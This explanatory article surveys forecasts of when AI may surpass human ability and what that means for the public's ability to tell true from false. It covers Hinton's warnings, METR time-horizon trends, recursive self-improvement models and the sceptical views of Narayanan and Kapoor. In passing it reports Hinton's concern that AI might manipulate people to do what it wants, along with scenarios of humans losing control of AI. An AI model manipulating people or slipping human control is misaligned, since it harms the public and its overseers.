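# How soon AI could become smarter than people, and what that would do to the public's ability to tell true from false

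## Two warnings and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do mental work, such as reading, writing, programming and recognising images. Most people know it through chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and programs that generate pictures, voices and video on request. Their spread raised two questions: how soon AI could become smarter than people, and whether the public will still be able to tell true from false when anyone can produce a convincing fake. In May 2023 the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave alarming answers to both in one interview.

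Hinton began working on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data, in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs, and that line of work led to the chatbots of the 2020s. Google bought the three men's company for $44 million. Hinton later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

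### The interview of May 2023

Hinton had just resigned from Google to talk freely about the risks of AI. His "immediate concern", as Cade Metz put it in the New York Times, was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet and that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also expected AI to upset the job market in time. He saw a threat to humanity "down the road", because future systems might pick up unexpected behaviour from the data they analyse and people were beginning to let AI systems run computer code that the systems had written.

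The worry about truth came first and the worry about superior machines second, but Hinton had also come to expect such machines much sooner. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said of AI smarter than people, adding that he obviously no longer thought so. Narayan, writing for Reuters in *‘Computers can outsmart us’*, summarized this as "far sooner" than Hinton and other experts had expected.

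How much sooner depends on which of Hinton's remarks one uses. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives a tentative range of 5 to 20 years. Two months before the Times interview, Hinton told CBS that he used to expect "general purpose A.I." in 20 to 50 years and now thought "20 years or less", according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. His old estimates differ, possibly because general-purpose AI and AI smarter than people are different things.

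In 2022 Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data than before, and Hinton came to think that these systems were better than the brain in some ways and worse in others. He extrapolated from recent progress, telling Metz to compare the AI of five years earlier with current AI, "take the difference and propagate it forwards". The argument depends on that pace continuing. Many of his students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical.

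### What he says in autumn 2026

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. He said they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The year is a deadline for safeguards, without which people could lose control of AI, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS explained in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). It is not a forecast for superintelligence, the usual word for AI far beyond the best human minds. Hinton reported that other people's forecasts for superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said "only a few years".

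*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covers an October interview in which Hinton told the Guardian that people "only have a couple of years to adapt". In November he warned of a large-scale incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he compared such an event to Chernobyl and said humanity would find out within a decade whether it can manage the risks. A year to legislate, two to adapt and ten to learn the outcome are compatible, and none of them is a forecast of when AI will pass human ability.

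Hinton's probabilities are harder to reconcile. Constantin reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades, while the headline of Alpañés's (2026) interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, gives his figure as 1%. Perhaps he was answering different questions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the higher figure as unscientific and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

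All of these remarks from 2026 are about controlling AI. None of them is about what ordinary people can know, which was the worry he had called immediate.

### Why the two claims are independent

People can make convincing fakes without superhuman AI. When Hinton gave his interview, a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had already spread online, and the Republican National Committee had just released invented scenes of China invading Taiwan. Prakash mentions both. An AI could also surpass every scientist at designing medicines without producing any false images.

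People can therefore accept one claim and reject the other, and some do. In November 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams argued that AI "does not even have to become superintelligent to threaten democracy", because existing systems can manipulate opinion. The same article quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who expects no superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, took nearly the opposite position in 2023. He expected intelligent machines to bring "a new era of enlightenment", Smithsonian Magazine reported.

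The two questions each have two possible answers, which gives four possible futures. The stories below are illustrations, not forecasts. In the table, "discernment" means the public's ability to accept true claims more readily than false ones.

| | Public discernment holds | Public discernment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | AI remains a useful but unreliable assistant through the 2030s. Fakes are everywhere, and people learn to treat an unsourced clip like an anonymous letter. They rely on outlets with a reputation to lose. | AI stalls near its present level, which is good enough for cheap fake video and cloned voices. Local newspapers close, few people check anything, and politicians wave away genuine recordings as fakes. |
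| **Fast AI progress** | AI overtakes top experts within a few years. Cameras sign their footage, and most people put doubtful claims to AI assistants that point them to sources they can open and read. | AI overtakes top experts within a few years. Rival systems give opposite answers, backed by arguments that hardly anyone can follow, and people pick the answer they like. |

The two failures in the right-hand column have different causes. If AI progresses slowly, people fail to tell true from false because fakes are easy to make and hard to check. If it progresses quickly, they could fail even with a reliable label on every image, because they could no longer follow the reasons for a claim.

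Neither claim logically implies the other, but progress in AI could still change the odds that the second is true. Better AI could make it easier both to produce fakes and to check them. Hinton suggested another connection in 2023, when he told CNN that AI might start "manipulating people to do what it wants", having learned how from human examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether more capable systems are more persuasive, because rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself show that they are.

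### What "smarter than humans" could mean

A forecast of when AI will become smarter than people has to define "smarter", because excelling at one skill isn't enough. Nobody calls pocket calculators smarter than people, even though they beat everyone at arithmetic. Three increasingly difficult milestones cover most of the debate, and the terms for them here are those used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

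An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than lose the AI. Programming is the natural first milestone because a computer can check much of the work by running tests.

A superhuman AI researcher also does the rest of AI research, including the parts that no test can immediately check, such as deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power and interpreting puzzling results. A company with such a system would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone covers only one profession, so a superhuman AI researcher might still be a mediocre lawyer.

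The third milestone is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks, including law, medicine and diplomacy. Hinton's "smarter than people" comes closest to this one. His "general purpose A.I." is nearer to what many forecasters call human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled people across nearly all mental work. That is a lower bar than beating top experts. Forecasters also define AGI differently, so two of them can give dates decades apart while expecting much the same events.

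The second milestone matters most for speed because an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may then be better at building the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and in the full sense of the term it runs without human help. Hinton told reporters in September that AI "is designing better AI", NDTV Profit reported, and he applied the term to what is happening now. Engineers' use of AI to write part of their code fits his description but not the full sense of the term.

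### How researchers measure progress

Two measures recur in arguments about pace. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, developed the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have the AI attempt the same tasks. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, along a curve of roughly this form:

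P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the AI's success rate drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. These hours measure how long a skilled person would take, and the AI may finish in minutes.

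A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI company Anthropic has its own version (AECI). Models take different sets of tests, but the sets overlap, so a statistical procedure can estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce the results. Researchers can then add harder tests when the best models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The units are arbitrary. A ten-point gain can be compared with earlier gains, but no score on the index corresponds to human level, and no value of the time horizon does either. To predict the date of an automated coder from either measure, a forecaster has to assume how high a value would be enough.

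### What "telling true from false" could mean

The second claim is just as vague, because people can tell true from false in several ways. Suppose a video appears in which the head of a bank announces that customers can no longer withdraw their money. A viewer might recognise the video as synthetic content, meaning that AI made it. She might judge the claim itself from what she knows about the bank and banking. She might know whom to trust, and look for a statement from the central bank or a newspaper with a good record. Or she might check independently by walking to a cash machine and trying to take out money.

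A person can have some of these four abilities without the others. For example, a viewer who believes the fake video can still learn the truth about the bank at a cash machine, and one who spots the fake may have no idea whether the bank is in trouble.

Synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI, can also be true. The bank may really have stopped withdrawals and used an AI-generated presenter to tell its customers. Authentic content can mislead, for example when a real video of a long queue outside the bank, shot years ago in another crisis, is shared as today's news. A perfect detector of AI-made video would reject the true announcement and pass the misleading video.

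Accounts of Hinton's warning differ on this point. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he fears fakes that regular people cannot distinguish from reality, which concerns the first ability. Metz quotes him on knowing "what is true", a broader warning that would come true only if judgement, trust and checking failed as well. Experiments in which people guess whether a photograph came from a camera provide direct evidence about the narrower warning, but only part of the evidence needed to judge the broader one.

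### Discernment and general scepticism

Psychologists who study belief in false news often show people a mix of true and false items and ask which ones they accept. Discernment is the gap between the two rates of acceptance:

discernment = share of true items accepted − share of false items accepted

General scepticism is something else, a lower readiness to believe anything, true or false. Invented figures show the difference.

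| Group | Accepts true items | Accepts false items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Readers after a warning about fakes | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Readers who have grown confused | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Readers who believe nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The warned readers have become more sceptical of true and false items alike, and no better at telling them apart. They fall for fewer fakes, which would look like a success in a study that counted only false items, but they now also reject half of the true ones. The confused readers have lost discernment. The last row shows the extreme case, in which readers are so sceptical that they have no discernment left, since they believe nothing false but also learn nothing from the news.

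Discernment also leaves out the volume of fakes, which is part of Hinton's warning. If one in ten items that reach the ordinary readers in the table is false, about 5% of what they accept is false. If half of the items are false, the figure rises to 30%, although the readers are as discerning as before. A growing supply of fakes can thus lead people to believe more falsehoods without making them worse judges, unless platforms, editors or the readers' own choice of sources keep most of the false items away from them.

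## The case that AI will pass human ability within a few years

People who expect AI to pass human ability within a few years usually argue in two steps. First, they extend recent trends, as Hinton did in 2023, and conclude that AI will soon manage research projects that take skilled people months. Then they argue that such AI would speed up AI research, making progress faster than past trends suggest. If the trends simply continue, very capable AI could arrive by about 2030, but a rapid jump from there to AI that beats top experts at almost everything depends on this speedup.

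### Extending the trends

Supporters of this case cite METR's time horizon more than any other measure. The first five values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), whose source is the technology news site The Information.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
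| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. After METR revised its tests in early 2026, the estimate rose to about tenfold a year, according to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure Faisal gives for METR's update of 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table shows a similar pace, with the horizon rising from 3 hours to 40 in 13 months, or doubling about every 3.5 months.

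If the horizon (the length of task AI completes half the time) was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work (about 170 hours) by mid-2027 and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) by mid-2028. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach a year of work in early 2030, which is still within a few years.

But the recent values are rough, because METR had few very long tasks and often guessed how long people would need for them. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The model's horizon could therefore be barely longer than its predecessor's, which was about five hours, or 13 times as long. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter Faster,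 Please! reports in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what the tests could measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its earlier tasks. The latest value is therefore less likely to reflect a ceiling in the tests. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the record time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too low.

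The horizon also depends a lot on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's figure, it is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. OpenAI's figures suggest a wider gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That puts the 50% horizon on such tasks at around three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tests.

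Someone extending trends would treat a gap of this kind as a delay. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, real research tasks lag METR's tests by a little over a year. The gap would be a more serious problem for the argument if it kept growing, but Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid growth in the gap it measured for internal tasks.

Capabilities indices cover more kinds of tests and also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found a clear acceleration in several. It seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so Epoch AI cautions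 that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR found that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

AI has improved quickly on tests designed to be hard. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on science questions written by specialists with doctoral training. Two years later they outscored such specialists, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress. Another test, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the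 OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that AI did around 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. The freelance jobs are the more persuasive evidence, because clients had paid people to do similar work and a model cannot complete them just by recalling facts.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, add perhaps another threefold a year, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together these gains equal a more than thirtyfold increase in computing power each year. By the same measure, the gain from GPT-2, which was barely coherent in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023 was about ten-million-fold.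 At thirtyfold a year, another gain of that size would take a little under five years.

Some people who accept the trend expect it to slow. The essay on METR's tenfold growth attributes the fast pace to companies' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. Once this training takes up a large share of their computing power, companies can't keep scaling it up as quickly. The author therefore expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of three years until human-level AI. METR's November figure shows no slowdown, though 2027 has yet to come.

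### How AI research could feed on itself

Extending a trend assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at about the usual rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this assumption will fail because AI is about to increase the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the amount of mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. AI labour has little effect while it is a tiny share of the total, but its share can rise quickly. If it equalled 1% of human research labour and grew twentyfold a year, it would overtake the human total in about a year and a half. From then on, the combined total would grow nearly as fast as AI labour.

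Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much the extra labour helps and how quickly research gets harder. A simple model from the economics of growth makes both explicit. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding labour raises the pace. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies the pace by only about 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly further gains get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

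While people do the research, L grows slowly and the rising difficulty holds back the pace. If AI does all of it, better software provides more research labour on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller, because research then gets harder faster than AI labour grows. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed six months for the first doubling.

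| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. This takes about three years with λ at 1.2, and about ten years with λ at 0.8. The fast case cannot continue forever, because the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. At some point the software must run into physical limits, which the model doesn't include.

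The acceleration depends only on the difference between the exponents, so a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.6 would give the same acceleration as a λ of 1.2 with a β of 1. It therefore doesn't require a λ above 1, which may seem unlikely because it means that doubling the labour more than doubles the pace. Better software could make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, which has the same effect as a higher λ.

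The model holds the stock of chips fixed, so all acceleration comes from software. This is conservative, because companies keep buying chips, and more chips mean more AI researchers. The model also assumes that computing power for experiments never becomes a separate limit, which makes rapid progress look more likely. AI researchers need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas. If a hundred times as many researchers share the same chips, each can run only a hundredth as many experiments. Unless they choose their experiments much better, the extra labour adds little, and the true value of λ is low.

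The feedback also requires AI to do essentially all of the research, because people's working hours limit the pace as long as they must approve each experiment or interpret its results. Forecasters who accept the argument therefore focus on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published new dates for that milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated five days earlier that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the use of AI in research had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the model above, if λ were 0.5, employees would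 have to become almost three times as productive to speed up progress that much.

The group used five simple methods and one elaborate simulation.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
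| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Feedback through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose good ideas and experiments. The group assumes progress will continue at its recent rate and estimates when AI will have enough research taste to do without human researchers. The calculation leaves out any further speed-up from automation. Its two dates differ because only one accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

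The uplift method takes staff's survey estimates of how much faster they work with AI and assumes this benefit keeps growing exponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used a similar calculation for programming in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtracted 1 from the uplift, so that no benefit counted as zero, and projected the remainder forward. For example, if programmers work twice as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every five months, the uplift reaches twentyfold, Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder, in about 21 months. In November, the authors consider exponential growth too cautious, but they also suspect that staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

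Another method avoids these estimates of speed by using Anthropic's automation levels. Anthropic had published a chart showing how much of its research AI handles at different levels of human help, and the group extended the chart's lines into the future. This method also ignores the possibility that automation speeds up further automation.

In the calculation with Epoch's index, each extra point has recently brought a larger gain in research speed than the point before, and the group assumes that this gain will keep growing linearly. If the staff surveys are accurate, the result is December 2027. If the whole speed-up has happened in the past year, the growth has been steeper and the date moves up to July.

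Davidson's toy model includes the feedback loop and produces superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. This is essentially the simple model's condition that λ is greater than β. Davidson's model assumes this condition, so its one-year result is not evidence that the condition holds.

The group ran its AI Futures Model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of these runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. In the typical run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation keeps speeding up progress. The median date is later if the group also requires a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because most of the runs it had kept go from 1.2 to 1.7 in less than six months.

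The February date is the least secure of the six. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7-fold or more by November. Filtering therefore keeps only a small share of the model's possible outcomes. Either one of those unlikely outcomes is happening, or the model is wrong in some way that also affects its predictions for 2027. A search for mistakes in its structure and inputs was inconclusive.

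Agreement among the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic. If its staff overrate their AI tools, or its recent pace was a temporary burst, several of the dates are wrong together. The authors wrote quickly and acknowledge possible errors in their modelling, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

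All things considered, the authors all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028, and Eli Lifland by around 2030. Their estimates of the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them consider this more likely than not and others don't.

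Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they are predicting what will happen if companies and governments ignore their advice. The assumption could well fail. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If a slowdown happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will remain untested.

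### Christiano and the lesson of mathematics

Christiano reached a similar view with a simpler argument. He helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable, and he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series Hinton co-founded. The lectures are mostly about the danger that people will lose control of AI, which he considers urgent because he expects rapid progress.

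Christiano's main example is mathematics. He told the audience that AI produced more mathematical progress in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had brought, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning, the science behind modern AI, had a month like that. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that by late November the mathematical results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge.

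He thinks this is possible because the two fields are similar enough. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and more affected by limits on computing power, but it attracts far more money and attention because Anthropic, OpenAI and others are trying to automate their own research. The comparison works for the parts of AI research in which a computer can quickly test an idea, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker for a new training method that takes weeks on thousands of chips to evaluate, because skill at proofs doesn't shorten that test.

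Christiano also argues from the long-run trend. He said progress cannot continue at its current pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years and considers another ten years of it reasonably likely. If the period since 2018 is any guide, he argues, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. This part of his argument does not depend on a feedback loop. In the summary they published with the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin attribute much faster gains within the next year or two to that loop.

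He is less certain about the loop than the lectures might suggest. Infobae reports that he had put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50% two months earlier and now put it at about two thirds, based on data he has little confidence in. These are in effect his odds that λ exceeds β in practice. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel summarised his view as a one in three chance, absent any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government in that time. The two-thirds and one-in-three estimates are compatible, because an acceleration could begin soon and still take more than a year to produce AI that powerful.

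### Mowshowitz's objection from within the camp

Many people who worry about advanced AI think the latest forecasts go too far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus among them is still that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and shares their fears, agrees in his review of the new forecasts that dates should move earlier. But he worries that "some are overreacting" and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

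He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. His timeline therefore differs from the AI Futures Project's by about a year, and he thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is clearly mistaken.

He objects partly to how people changed their forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months, and anyone who took them seriously should have changed their forecasts then. The large jump after METR's assessment suggests to him that people were correcting an old mistake, and he asks whether a few points on a graph would really change their views that much. METR's assessment is stronger evidence than the companies' statements, because its researchers saw internal data and had less reason to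 exaggerate, but it covers only one company over about a year.

Mowshowitz also points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. In the simple model with β at 1, lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.8 lengthens the time for a thousandfold improvement from three years to ten, and a single year of noisy data is hardly enough to distinguish between the two values.

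## The case that progress will be slower

Most people who expect slower progress accept that AI is improving fast, but think that human-level AI will take longer than the trends suggest or that society will need decades to absorb it. A smaller number make the much stronger claim that today's methods can never produce human-level AI. Their forecasts can be decades later than the AI Futures Project's. The median expert whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 expected AGI, on a demanding definition, in 2050. The arguments for slower progress concern how slowly people adopt technology, what AI still can't do, how much computing power and money it needs, and whether companies will hold back on purpose.

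### Adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, new habits and changes in how firms are organised. AI companies can speed up invention and innovation, but institutions set the pace of diffusion.

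Narayanan's favourite example, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work. They took 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, so they could rearrange the whole building around an assembly line. They also had to hire and train workers differently. Narayanan thinks the equivalent stage for AI has hardly begun, even in software.

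Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the rules that follow them, to keep AI out of high-stakes work for a long time.

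The figures on everyday use are now old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. In late November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that purchases by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had risen 80-fold in three months from a tiny base. That is very fast, but a consumer can try a shopping agent in minutes, whereas a hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has to change its procedures, its insurance and possibly the law.

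Narayanan also doubts that speeding up one step speeds up the whole job by as much. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI wrote the code instantly and left the rest unchanged, a three-day job would still take two days.

This is all compatible with Hinton's claim about speed. In a September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. For example, AI could surpass top experts in 2028 and still take until 2050 to change how hospitals and courts work.

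The adoption argument affects the date of human-level AI only if AI must be widely used to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two views on this. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchange between research and practical use, because later steps depend on earlier ones and users discover problems that researchers don't anticipate in the laboratory.

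The best reply is that AI companies use their own products. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval to let Claude design experiments, or have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. Narayanan answers that even a very clever AI couldn't cure cancer in a laboratory, because clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. This is a good point about medicine, but making an AI better at mathematics, programming or legal reasoning doesn't require a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

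### Abilities that AI still lacks

A new clerk at an insurance company spends the first few months learning which claims need a second look and whom to ask about them. A language model in the same job can keep notes or read a long file of instructions before each task, but its underlying abilities don't change after its training ends. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Critics such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also point out that language models lack lasting memory and are inconsistent, sometimes failing at tasks they can do.

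Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with much of this list. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him as saying that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world". He also complained of "jagged intelligence", meaning that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at elementary mathematics. He told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, for example in continual learning, memory or long-term planning.

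Yet Hassabis expects these breakthroughs soon. The February forecast below comes from Observer, and the others come from the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast for AGI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years away |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner |
| October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

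In less than a year, his latest date moved from 2035 to 2029. He has admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his private view may have moved less than his public date. Still, someone can believe that AI lacks important abilities and also expect it to reach human level within three years.

Consistency matters more in longer tasks. Suppose an AI has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. It would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37%. This may be one reason why AI does worse in real work than on tests. Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI's systems reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes.

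But by the same arithmetic, reliability could improve quickly without a breakthrough. An AI that makes mistakes in 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it makes half as many mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Each time the error rate halves, the AI can manage tasks twice as long, and an AI that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better still.

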